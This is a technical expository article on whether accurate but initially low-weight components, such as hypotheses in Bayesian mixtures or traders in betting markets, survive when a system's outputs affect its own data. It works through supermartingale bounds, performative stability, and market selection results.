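# Do accurate but low-influence components survive in learning systems whose outputs shape their data?

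## What it means for an accurate component to survive

Many learning systems combine several parts and adjust each part's share of influence according to its past performance. A weather service may average the forecasts of several models, an asset market pools the bets of many traders, and some neural networks pass each input to a few specialised subnetworks. When the system only observes the world, a part that predicts well ends up with most of the influence, which is a long-established result in statistics. But if the system's output also affects what happens next, the most influential part helps produce the data that every other part has to predict, and an accurate part that starts with almost no influence may never be tested fairly.

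*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose the bank estimates the risk of default by averaging several scoring models, and one of them is right about how borrowers respond to interest rates. The bank has little faith in that model and gives it a millionth of the total weight. As loans come due, will the model gain influence, keep the same influence, or drop out?

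If the bank weighs its models by Bayes' rule, the right model will probably never lose much of its influence, however strongly the bank's rates affect its borrowers. But this holds only under a strict definition of "right", and a model that starts with a millionth of the total influence may keep that share without gaining more.

A *component* is a hypothesis, trader, model, expert, subnetwork or solution strategy that competes with others inside one learning system. Its *weight* is the share of the system's output that it controls, such as a scoring model's share of the bank's average or a trader's share of a market's wealth. A component *vanishes* if its weight tends to zero and *survives* otherwise. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) use both words in roughly this way for traders in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. A component *grows from rare* if its weight increases from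 a starting value close to zero.

The bank's output can affect its data in two ways. In *outcome feedback*, a high rate changes the borrower's chance of default, and the bank scores all its models on the changed outcome. In *selective feedback*, the system scores or trains only the component or action it chose on that round. For example, if the bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

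### How a Bayesian mixture shifts weight

The cleanest system of this kind is the Bayesian mixture. As Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter set it out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), it starts from a class of hypotheses, each with a prior weight, and each hypothesis gives probabilities for the next observation in the light of all the earlier ones. The mixture's probability for an outcome is the weighted average of the components' probabilities. Once the outcome is in, every weight changes by the same rule:

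new weight = old weight × component's probability of the outcome ÷ mixture's probability of the outcome

Suppose a component gave an event a probability of 0.7 and the mixture gave it 0.5. The component's weight goes up by 40% if the event happens (0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4) and down by 40% if it does not (0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6). The weights still add up to one, so the update only moves influence between components.

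The rule has a useful consequence for *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Write p for the component's probabilities, m for the mixture's, w₀ for the component's initial weight and wₙ for its weight after n rounds with outcomes x₁ to xₙ. Applying the rule n times gives

wₙ = w₀ × [p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)] ÷ [m(x₁) × … × m(xₙ)]

and taking logarithms gives

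mixture's total log loss − component's total log loss = ln(wₙ ÷ w₀) ≤ ln(1 ÷ w₀)

where the last step holds because no weight can exceed one. The equality is more informative than the bound. The margin by which a component has out-predicted the mixture is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which its weight has grown, so a component cannot go on out-predicting the mixture for ever without taking it over.

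This is the reasoning behind the best-known result about such mixtures, due to Ray Solomonoff. His universal mixture gives weight to every computer program that could generate the data, with less weight for more complex programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) restates the result that the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any program by at most the program's complexity. On this scale, a prior of one in a million corresponds to a complexity of about 20 bits. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives a version in expectation. It uses *relative entropy*, the expected extra log loss per round from using one probability distribution when another is true. If the data come from a component with initial weight w₀, the expected total relative entropy of the mixture's forecasts over all rounds is at most ln(1 ÷ w₀).

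A small example shows how slow this can be and how sudden it looks. An event has a real probability of 0.7 on every round, and the system cannot affect it. One hypothesis gives 0.7 and starts with a weight of 10⁻⁶. Its only rival gives 0.5 and has all the rest. The rival's relative entropy is

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.082 nats per round

The logarithm of the ratio between the two weights starts at about −13.8 and rises by 0.082 nats per round on average (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The hypotheses therefore reach even odds after about 13.8 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 168 rounds. If the log ratio rises at exactly its average rate, the weights change as follows.

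| Rounds | Weight of the correct hypothesis | Mixture's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5000 |
| 50 | 0.00006 | 0.5000 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.5007 |
| 150 | 0.19 | 0.537 |
| 168 | 0.50 | 0.600 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.687 |
| 250 | 0.999 | 0.700 |

The forecast barely changes for the first hundred rounds, although the correct hypothesis's weight grows more than 3,000-fold in that time. Luck typically shifts the point at which it overtakes its rival by about 60 rounds in either direction. A prior a thousand times smaller would delay that point by only 84 rounds, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the initial weight. The wait depends much more on how wrong the rival is. Against a rival that assigns a probability of 0.65, the same hypothesis would need about 2,450 rounds.

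Solomonoff judged a mixture by the total squared error of its forecasts, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still uses this criterion. For yes-or-no events, the squared error is at most half the relative entropy, so its expected total here is at most 6.9. An error of 0.2 on each of 168 rounds would give a total squared error of 6.7, so the example nearly reaches the bound.

### What changes when the output affects the outcome

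The bank's interest rates can now affect defaults again. On each round, the system uses some rule, which can be any rule, to produce an output from the weights and the record so far. The outcome then occurs with a probability that may depend on that output and on everything that came before. A component is *conditionally accurate* if it gives the right probabilities for outcomes given the system's output, whichever component dominates the system. In the bank, a conditionally accurate model might put the chance of default at 10% for a low rate and 30% for a high rate, and be right about both.

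To see what happens to such a component, follow one divided by its weight. An outcome x multiplies this quantity by m(x) ÷ p(x), by the update rule turned upside down. And since the component is accurate, x really does occur with probability p(x). The average over all outcomes is therefore

expected new value of 1/w = (1/w) × sum of [p(x) × m(x) ÷ p(x)] = (1/w) × sum of m(x) = 1/w

The component's probabilities cancel and the mixture's add up to one. If the component rules out an outcome to which the mixture gives positive probability, the sum omits that outcome and the expected value falls. This quantity is a *supermartingale*, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its present value.

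In the bank example, suppose the mixture puts the chance of default at 20%. At the high rate, where the real chance is 30%, a default multiplies 1/w by 0.2 ÷ 0.3 and a repayment multiplies it by 0.8 ÷ 0.7, so the average multiplier is 0.3 × 0.667 + 0.7 × 1.143 = 1. At the low rate, where the real chance is 10%, the average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1. The higher interest rate triples the risk of default but doesn't change the average, because it also triples the component's forecast.

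Even though 1/w does not rise on average, it can still rise by chance, and in 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville showed how to bound the probability of a large rise. The ratio of 1/w to its starting value begins at one and is never negative. If the process is stopped the first time this ratio reaches 1/δ, if it ever does, the expected ratio at the stop is still at most one. The probability of reaching 1/δ, multiplied by 1/δ, is therefore also at most one, so the component's weight has at most a probability δ of *ever* falling below a fraction δ of its starting value. A conditionally accurate model that starts with a weight of one in a million has at most a 10% chance of ever dropping below one in ten million, and at most a 1% chance of ever dropping below one in a hundred million, however many loans are made and however strong the feedback is.

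Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove this for data with any dependence on the past. Letting δ go to zero then implies that the component survives with probability one. Cohen and Hutter also prove this lemma in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) contains the same result for an agent whose own actions help generate its observations.

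*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes statistical testing as a game in which a forecaster posts odds, a sceptic bets against them, and the outcome settles the bet. In the result above, the accurate component corresponds to the forecaster and the rest of the mixture to the sceptic. The component's weight falls by a factor of ten only if the sceptic has multiplied a stake by ten while betting against correct odds. Feedback doesn't give the sceptic an advantage, because the odds already account for the system's output.

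"Accurate" here means accurate about the outcomes the system records, which may not be the outcomes that matter to its users. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system will record harm. While the recording works, the two make identical forecasts, so their relative weights stay fixed. If the recording fails, the weight of the hypothesis about real harm should fall in expectation, perhaps by a lot.

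### Survival without growth

Bengio and colleagues show with a simple construction that a conditionally accurate component may shrink and stay small. Suppose the correct component starts with a weight of 10⁻⁶ and gives the first outcome "yes" a probability of 0.1, while its rival gives "yes" a probability of 1. In nine runs out of ten, the first outcome is "no", which rules out the rival. In the tenth, the correct component's weight falls to about 10⁻⁷ and stays there, because the two components make the same predictions from then on.

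An accurate component gains weight when its forecasts differ from the mixture's on outcomes that the system actually brings about. On each round, the logarithm of its weight rises in expectation by the relative entropy of the mixture's forecast, which is zero when that forecast is already right. Suppose that the bank's dominant model puts the chance of default at 10% whatever the rate, and that the bank only ever charges the low rate. The dominant model and the conditionally accurate model then both give the correct chance of default for every loan the bank makes, so the conditionally accurate model's weight stays at one in a million however many loans the bank issues. About 90 loans at the high rate would bring it to even odds.

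The system's forecasts do not suffer from this. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two forecasters who see the same data come to agree about the whole future, with probability one under the true distribution, provided that the forecaster who may be wrong gives positive probability to every event that the true distribution does. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the full proof. A mixture that contains the truth at any positive weight meets this condition, because the probability it gives any event is at least that weight times the event's true probability. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a similar result for infinitely repeated games, where each player's moves affect what the others do next. If the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually played, they eventually predict one another accurately.

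Decisions, however, depend on forecasts for outputs that the system has not tried. The bank in the example predicts its low-rate loans perfectly but is wrong about what a high rate would do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes the same problem in agents that choose the best action by their current beliefs. Where a wrong action could do permanent damage, such an agent avoids actions that look dangerous, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct its prior.

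A system could instead deliberately consider low-weight components, and Bengio and colleagues tested how this affects safety and reward. Their agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so it started with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. It favoured options with high expected reward, so its beliefs shaped its data. An episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. A safety check blocked any option that looked too dangerous under any hypothesis whose weight was above a cutoff. The cutoff has to be below about one in 10,000 to guarantee with 90% probability that the check always includes the true hypothesis. Cutoffs close to zero also let many false hypotheses block options, so the check blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little.

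### Where the argument stops

The supermartingale argument requires outcomes to occur with the component's own probabilities, but many components that are right in some sense don't meet this requirement. Suppose the bank also has a model that puts the chance of default at 30% whatever the rate, and that the bank charges the high rate whenever its average forecast is above 20%. If this model dominated, the bank would charge the high rate and 30% of borrowers would default. If the model with the flat 10% forecast dominated, the bank would charge the low rate and 10% would default. Both models are *accurate when dominant*, meaning that they give the right probabilities only if the system follows them. Each forecast is a *fixed point*, a prediction that is correct for the data that result from using it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model with this property performatively stable.

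Nothing keeps such a component from vanishing while it has little weight. When the 10% model dominates, the 30% model's forecasts are wrong by about 0.116 nats per loan, and it loses nine tenths of its weight roughly every 20 loans. If the 30% model had started with most of the weight, the 10% model would have vanished instead. In either case, the bank's records will seem to support the model that started with more weight.

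The mixture also may not contain a conditionally accurate component in the first place. When the data include the reactions of other learners, a correct hypothesis has to describe those learners, who may be as complicated as the system itself. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect". The best reply to any beliefs over these strategies is also of this form, so each player's list can include the strategy the other is using. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply falls outside the list. Leike and colleagues construct a very large class that avoids this problem, but they rely on an idealised device that answers questions about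 programs that themselves consult the device. Without a correct component, the weights in even the simplest mixture may never settle. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails, whose weights swing between nearly zero and nearly one for ever.

Selective feedback also weakens the guarantee if the system scores only the component it chose. The components are then no longer scored on the same outcomes, so there is no common mixture forecast to divide by and the cancellation fails. An accurate component that the system never consults also cannot build up a record. Skipping a round altogether is harmless, because a weight that does not change keeps the same inverse. Cohen and Hutter rely on this for hypotheses about a human mentor whom their agent consults only occasionally.

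A component that is still learning can lose its influence even if its forecasts converge to the truth, because small early errors add up. A component that estimates a single unknown frequency from the data loses about ½ ln n nats more over n rounds than one that had the right frequency from the start. Its weight relative to that component shrinks roughly as 1/√n, by a factor of about 100 after 10,000 rounds, and tends to zero. It would survive if its errors shrank fast enough to keep its total extra loss finite. With feedback, the dominant component also influences which data the learning component learns from.

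Finally, the cancellation depends on Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by exactly p(x) ÷ m(x). Other rules, such as the gradient steps that adjust softmax weights in a neural network, need separate analysis. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian learner never converges on the correct model if it makes even tiny random errors, zero on average, in how it balances its old weights against each new observation.

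## Traders in asset markets

In an asset market the competing components are traders, and each trader's weight is their share of total wealth. Traders whose bets pay off can place larger bets next time, so they have more effect on later prices. Economists have long argued from this that markets favour people who are right. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that even if managers do not know how to maximise profit, firms that happen to act as if they did will grow, and the rest will lose resources. In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the same reasoning to financial assets. Cootner argued that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, and that their growing bets would pull prices towards true values.

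Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the *market selection hypothesis*. It went without a formal test for decades, and its original version, about firms, is weaker than it sounds. Blume and Easley cite a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that firms maximising their expected discounted dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while other rules give a firm some chance of lasting for ever. The theory is stronger for traders, because a simple betting market is a Bayesian mixture.

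### Why wealth follows Bayes' rule

Suppose there is one asset for each possible outcome. Each asset pays one unit of wealth if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, and one unit of each is for sale on each round. Total wealth is also one, and every trader spends all their wealth on some combination of the assets. A trader who spends a fraction a of their wealth on an asset with price m will have a ÷ m times as much wealth as before if its outcome occurs. To maximise the expected growth rate of wealth, the trader maximises the expected value of ln a − ln m. The trader can choose only a, so prices don't affect the best choice, which is to spend on each asset a fraction of wealth equal to the probability of its outcome. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule.

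If everyone bets in this way, the money spent on an asset is the sum of each trader's wealth times that trader's belief. There is one unit for sale, so this sum is also the price:

price = wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs

new wealth = old wealth × trader's belief in the outcome ÷ price of the outcome

These formulas are the same as those for a mixture's forecast and update, with wealth in place of posterior probability. Blume and Easley (2006) conclude in *The Market Organism* that such a market is a Bayesian learner, even though no trader in it needs to learn.

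Suppose a trader with 1% of the wealth gives an event a probability of 0.7, and a rival with the other 99% gives it 0.5. The price of a bet on the event is 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.502. If the event happens, the small trader's share of the wealth rises to 0.01 × 0.7 ÷ 0.502, or about 1.39%. If it does not, the share falls to 0.01 × 0.3 ÷ 0.498, or about 0.60%. When 0.7 is the correct probability, the share rises by about 16% in expectation. The small trader gains on the rival at 0.082 nats per round, the same rate as the hypothesis with this belief in the mixture, and they reach equal wealth after about 56 rounds.

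The market can't do better than its best trader, however. If the real probability is 0.6 and two traders believe it is 0.5 and 0.7, the belief of 0.5 has a slightly smaller relative entropy (0.0201 against 0.0226 nats per round). The trader at 0.5 slowly gains all the wealth and the price settles at 0.5, though an even split of wealth would have given the right price.

### Making money on average and still going broke

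Some economists have argued the opposite, that badly informed "noise traders" can survive. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues showed in 1990 that such traders may earn higher expected returns than rational ones because they take more risk. Blume and Easley reply that expected returns do not determine which traders survive.

In a version of their example, each trader bets on tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and money on the correct side doubles. An accurate trader puts 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails, while an overconfident one puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails. The overconfident trader's expected wealth grows by 16% per toss, against only 4% for the accurate trader. But the expected logarithm of wealth falls by 0.29 per toss for the overconfident trader and rises by 0.02 for the accurate one. Over a long run of tosses, the overconfident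 trader's wealth therefore shrinks by about a quarter per toss, while the accurate trader's grows by about 2%. The overconfident trader's expected wealth is high only because of a few very lucky runs.

De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that noise traders could still thrive as a group, because a few of them will always have been lucky. Blume and Easley trace this result to letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. With infinitely many traders, each tossing a separate coin, the lucky few would keep the group's total wealth growing at the 16% average forever. In any finite group, even the luckiest traders eventually fall behind and the group's share of wealth tends to zero, though this takes longer in a larger group.

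### The conditions for market selection

Real traders also consume some of their wealth, and Blume and Easley found in 1992 that differences in how much they save strongly affect who survives. If traders follow fixed rules for saving and betting, the winner is the one whose wealth share has the highest expected growth rate, and a perfectly rational trader with other goals may lose. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni modeled traders who plan both saving and betting over an infinite future. He found that if all are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, every survivor has correct beliefs in the long run. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a broad class of economies where survival depends only on patience and beliefs.

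The result depends on three conditions. Markets must be *complete*, meaning traders can bet on every outcome. Traders must have the same *discount factor*, the value they place on consumption one period later relative to consumption now. The total amount available to consume must stay within fixed bounds.

The argument compares marginal utilities, or how much each trader values one more unit of consumption. In a complete market, traders A and B trade until B's marginal utility divided by A's equals a constant times the probability A gave to everything that has happened divided by the probability B gave it, with each probability discounted for time. If A's discounted probability becomes infinitely large relative to B's, B's marginal utility must become infinitely large relative to A's. A cannot consume more than the economy's fixed maximum, so A's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. B's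 must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if B's consumption goes to zero. The traders' attitudes to risk affect only how fast this happens.

Blume and Easley summarise each trader's prospects in a *survival index*:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. The formula also shows how much impatience lowers a trader's index. If the real probability is again 0.7, a correct trader with a discount factor of 0.90 has an index of −0.105. A trader who believes it is 0.5 but has a discount factor of 0.98 has an index of about −0.102, and so drives the correct trader out by saving more.

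A trader with the highest index doesn't always survive, either. When several traders tie for the highest index, their relative wealth follows a random walk. Each of the tied traders with the most extreme beliefs holds nearly all the wealth infinitely often, so prices never settle. If there are at least four possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of the tied rivals can vanish even though no rival has a higher index.

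The step about A's marginal utility requires a bound on total consumption. In an economy that grows forever, A's consumption can rise without limit, and the value that A places on another unit can fall to zero. Blume and Easley's corrected index adds a term for growth, which favours traders whose marginal utility falls slowly. Suppose the economy grows by 2% per round and the real probability is 0.7. A correct trader's utility is the logarithm of consumption, while a rival who believes 0.65 has a utility proportional to the square root of consumption. The rival's error puts it at a disadvantage of 0.0056 nats per round, which would drive it out of a bounded economy. In this growing economy, the growth term gives the rival an advantage of 0.5 × ln 1.02, or 0.0099, so the rival takes over.

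### Learning the truth too slowly to survive

So far each trader has had fixed beliefs. Easley and colleagues put traders who learn into the betting market, which has no consumption and where the same random process generates every outcome. Some of these traders are Bayesian, and others use *no-regret* algorithms, which computer scientists designed to do well without assuming any particular process. A trader's *regret* after T rounds is the total log growth that the trader's wealth would have had under the fixed division of wealth that was best in hindsight, minus the log growth it actually had. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero.

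For any two traders in the market, prices affect both in the same way and cancel, which leaves

ln(A's wealth ÷ B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret + a constant

A trader therefore survives only if their *total* regret stays within a constant of every rival's, which is much stricter than requiring regret per round to go to zero. Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the observed frequencies differ slightly from those probabilities by chance. This regret averages about (S − 1) ÷ 2 nats in a market with S outcomes, or half a nat for a yes-or-no event, however long the market runs. A Bayesian whose prior covers finitely many models, one of them correct, also has constant expected regret.

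The best no-regret algorithms guarantee a regret of order log T, which is too much for a trader to survive against a rival who knows the truth. Suppose a learner's regret grows as ln T. After 1,000 rounds its average loss is about 0.007 nats per round, and its forecasts are nearly perfect. But its total loss is ln 1,000, so it has about a thousandth of the wealth of that rival if they started equal. After a million rounds it has about a millionth. The small losses add up without limit, as they do for a mixture component that is still estimating a frequency and for Bayesians who spread their prior over a continuum of models. Blume and Easley also find that among Bayesians who all learn the truth, those with more parameters to estimate vanish.

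The Bayesian has this advantage only if the exact truth is on its list of models. If the real probability is 0.7 and the closest model on the list says 0.69, the Bayesian settles on 0.69 and loses about 0.000235 nats per round forever. If this Bayesian and the learner whose regret is ln T start equal, they would do as follows on average.

| Rounds | Slightly wrong Bayesian's wealth ÷ learner's wealth |
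|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 790 |
| 4,250 | 1,560 |
| 10,000 | 950 |
| 45,600 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.000006 |

Traders' wealth after 10,000 steps can be a misleading guide to which one eventually wins, as in a simulation by Easley and colleagues. The real probability was 0.7. The no-regret learner had 0.7 among its options, but the closest model available to the Bayesian was 0.8. The Bayesian still held half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 steps, but in the second half of a million-step run the learner held almost all of it almost all the time. Easley and colleagues estimate that a Bayesian whose closest model is off by ε can hold out for a time of order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret and 1/ε³ against one with logarithmic regret.

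Two Bayesian traders can share the market indefinitely if both include the correct model among those they consider. In another of the simulations, one trader spread an even prior over three models and the other over the same three plus one more. Once both have found the correct model, they bet identically and their relative wealth stops changing. Their wealth then stays in the ratio of their prior weights on that model, one third to one quarter, so the first trader holds about 57% of the total. A Bayesian trader who initially gives the correct model little weight loses part of their share of the wealth while learning, then keeps the rest.

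### Missing assets, cautious bets and lucky traders

Blume and Easley construct a market in which the trader with correct beliefs loses almost all share of the wealth because one kind of bet is missing. Two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, and the other always believes the asset will triple it. Given their preferences, each saves one eighth of their wealth times the return they expect, so the correct trader saves a quarter and the optimist three eighths. Both receive the same actual return, so the optimist's wealth relative to the correct trader's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the correct trader has only 1.7% of the total after ten periods. The correct trader's consumption decisions are all sensible, but no asset allows a bet against the optimist's forecast, so correct beliefs bring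 no extra return. The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley admit, but it requires only that a market be missing, and many are missing in real economies.

Caution has a gentler effect. Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study a prediction market where traders stake only a fraction c of what the Kelly rule recommends. Such a trader bets like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is

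effective belief = c × own belief + (1 − c) × price

In the main example, the true probability is 0.6, and two traders believe it is 0.3 and 0.8. With full Kelly bets, the trader who believes 0.8 is closer to the truth in relative entropy, so that trader ends up with all the wealth and the price goes to 0.8. With bets a hundredth of that size, both traders survived in simulations of 100,000 rounds, and the average price was about 0.6.

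The formula for effective beliefs explains why. If c is 0.1 and the price rises to 0.7, the pessimist bets as though the probability were 0.66 and the optimist as though it were 0.71. The pessimist is closer to the true value of 0.6 and therefore gains wealth, which lowers the price. If the price drops below 0.6, the optimist gains. Kets and colleagues conjecture that for very small bets, the average wealth shares approach those that make the price correct, which here are 40% for the pessimist and 60% for the optimist.

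None of this threatens a trader who is exactly right. Let q be the real probability, m the price and e the trader's effective belief. The expected factor by which one divided by the trader's wealth changes in a round is

q × m ÷ e + (1 − q) × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − e)

This is convex in e and equals one at e = q and e = m, so it is below one in between. A cautious bettor who is right always has an effective belief between the truth and the price, so the supermartingale bound from the Bayesian mixture still applies. But the bettor's wealth grows more slowly. At a price of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.7, a full Kelly bettor gains 0.082 nats per round, while one who stakes a tenth as much gains 0.015. If cautious traders with opposite errors already hold the price near the truth, the accurate trader has almost nothing to win and may hold little wealth for a very long time.

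*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) describes a strange failure, in which traders with correct beliefs lose to traders who are merely lucky. An urn starts with one white ball and one red ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see into the urn, so they always know the true probability of drawing red. Unskilled traders never look, and each keeps one fixed belief about that probability. There is a continuum of unskilled traders, whose beliefs cover every value between zero and one.

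The urn's draws have the same distribution as tosses of a coin whose bias is chosen at random in advance, with every bias equally likely. The unskilled traders as a group are an evenly weighted mixture over all possible biases, so together they give exactly the right probability to every sequence of colours. One of them is certain to hold the right bias, although the probability that any particular trader holds it is zero.

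Forecasting alone therefore gives neither group an advantage, and the outcome depends on how much each group saves. If traders' utility is the square root of consumption, an unskilled trader whose belief matches the sequence so far expects high returns from further bets and saves heavily. The skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's then falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws, or by a factor of about 100 after 10,000 draws. With logarithmic utility, expected returns do not affect saving, and the skilled group would keep its original share.

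Prices still become correct. As the urn fills, one more ball hardly changes its composition, so the real chance of red converges to the lucky trader's fixed belief. Massari proves the same result for all economies of this type in which a positive share of traders has correct beliefs. If there were only finitely many unskilled traders, the skilled ones would eventually win, because no unskilled trader's belief would exactly match the final proportion of red balls.

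### Influence on prices without wealth

Massari's market ends up with the right price and no skilled traders. By contrast, Massari describes earlier work by Leonid Kogan and colleagues and by Jakša Cvitanić and Semyon Malamud in which traders with wrong beliefs may vanish and still affect prices permanently. This happens in economies where traders consume only at the end, if the traders with wrong beliefs bet heavily on assets that pay in extremely unlikely events.

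A trader with very little wealth can still affect the price, because the price depends on an average of traders' probabilities weighted by wealth. Suppose a trader with a millionth of the wealth gives a disaster a probability of 0.1, while everybody else gives it a probability of one in a billion. The weighted average is about one in ten million, so the trader makes insurance against the disaster a hundred times more expensive. For a fixed disaster, this effect would fade as the trader's wealth went to zero. It lasts if the outcomes that matter to the asset become rarer as fast as the trader becomes poorer. *Market selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2020) gives separate necessary and sufficient conditions for surviving and for affecting prices in the long run, across economies with very different endowments, beliefs and preferences.

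A component's weight in a mixture of forecasts can be a poor measure of its influence, because a component with negligible weight may still contribute nearly all of the probability the mixture assigns to one rare outcome.

### When prices change what people are betting on

In all of these markets, the traders cannot affect the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose instead that a firm's success depends on its share price, perhaps because a high price makes it easier to raise money or hire good staff. For example, a project might succeed with probability 0.24 + 0.6 × price, where price is the price of a bet on its success. If nearly all the wealth belongs to a trader who always believes the probability is 0.5, the price is close to 0.5 and the real probability is close to 0.54.

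A conditionally accurate trader, who knows the formula and bets according to it at whatever price the market sets, gains about 0.0032 nats per round at first. As this trader gets richer, the price rises and the real probability rises with it, towards the fixed point of 0.6. The rival, who believes the probability is 0.5, then loses 0.020 nats per round, about six times the accurate trader's initial gain, so the feedback here speeds up the accurate trader's growth. The equation for relative wealth still holds, because it only compares what two traders bet on the outcome that occurred. The bound on how far an accurate trader can fall also still holds.

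A trader who always believes 0.6 is accurate only when dominant, like the bank's 30% model. While the price is near 0.5, this belief's error is 0.0074 nats per round and the rival's is 0.0032, so the trader vanishes if it starts small but would win if it started large. Blume and Easley raise almost exactly this question and say they do not know whether traders whose forecasts would be correct if they were alone in the market would win. In their 1982 work on learning, correct expectations were stable once nearly everyone held them, but a market that started elsewhere could end up somewhere quite different. They expect the same here, and this example shows the same pattern.

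The link between regret and relative wealth still holds when traders influence outcomes, because it is an accounting identity. But in the regret theorems, "the best fixed rule in hindsight" now means the best rule for outcomes that the actual traders helped to cause. If the trader who always believes 0.5 dominates, the observed frequency is 0.54, and the best fixed rule in hindsight is to bet 54%. The record doesn't show that a richer optimist would have made 0.6 correct.

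Feedback can also make it profitable to be wrong. Hirshleifer, Subrahmanyam and Titman (2006), in *Feedback and the success of irrational investors*, model investors who trade for reasons unrelated to a firm's real prospects. Their trades move the share price, which affects the firm's cash flows and therefore what the shares are worth. Suppose irrational buyers push a share from 100 to 104 and pay 102 on average. If the share is still worth 100, they lose 2 per share. But if the higher price improves the firm's business enough to make the share worth 103, they gain 1.

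Hirshleifer and colleagues stress that these expected profits are not a reward for bearing risk, so their argument differs from the earlier defence of noise traders. The irrational investors were wrong about the firm when they formed their beliefs, but their own trades made the investment a good one. An investor with positive expected profits may still not survive in the long run, as the overconfident coin bettor shows. But these profits do undermine Friedman's intuition that trading on bad information must lose money. They also mean that a rational investor who ignores the effect of price on cash flow may forecast less accurately than an irrational one.

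Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, follow wealth over time in a market where each round brings good or bad news, and the chance of good news equals the population's average belief. The price is also an average of beliefs, but weighted by wealth. The two averages differ when the rich disagree with everyone else, so the price can differ from the true chance of good news. Each person updates their belief by giving more weight to recent news. People also die at random and are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs and a standard endowment.

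Suppose the real chance of good news is 0.50 and the price implies 0.45. Someone who believes 0.50 gains about 1% on average in the next round, and someone who wrongly believes 0.60 gains about 3%. In logarithms, the accurate person gains 0.5% on average and the other loses 1.5%, so selection still favours the accurate person, but it has too little time to work. In a simulation of a million people over 300 years, with an average life of about 50 years, the price was usually within 1% of the real probability but sometimes off by more than 15%. If the price were steadily one percentage point away from a real probability of 0.5, an accurate person trading every week for 50 years would multiply their wealth by only about 1.7 relative to the market, and lucky bold bets can earn far more than that in a lifetime. Although nobody in the simulation had better information, the richest 0.1% each had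 at least about 50 times the wealth of someone who had never gained or lost by trading.

Bouchaud and Farmer say that deaths are essential to this failure and that the self-fulfilling feedback is secondary. When people in the model live forever and learn from the whole record, they converge on a shared belief, which differs between runs but is correct because it sets the odds. With deaths, a suitable external source of slowly changing odds could produce the same pattern of wealth without any feedback.

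Individual traders may also control the outcome directly, like a politician who bets on a vote. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) analyse two people, Alice and Bob, who each have some private information about a candidate. Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not trade after her. Both then vote yes or no, and the asset pays the average of their votes, which is 1, ½ or 0. A trader's profit depends on how much closer they moved the price to this final value, measured, for instance, by the reduction in squared error.

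Suppose Alice has moved the price from 0.5 to a higher value m and plans to vote yes. Bob can move the price to 1 and vote yes, for a profit of (1 − m)², or move it back to 0.5 and vote no, for a profit of (m − 0.5)². He prefers to vote yes as long as m is at most 0.75. If Alice thinks Bob is likely enough to trade, she sets the price at 0.75. They both vote yes, and she earns 0.1875 while he earns 0.0625, whatever either of them thinks of the candidate.

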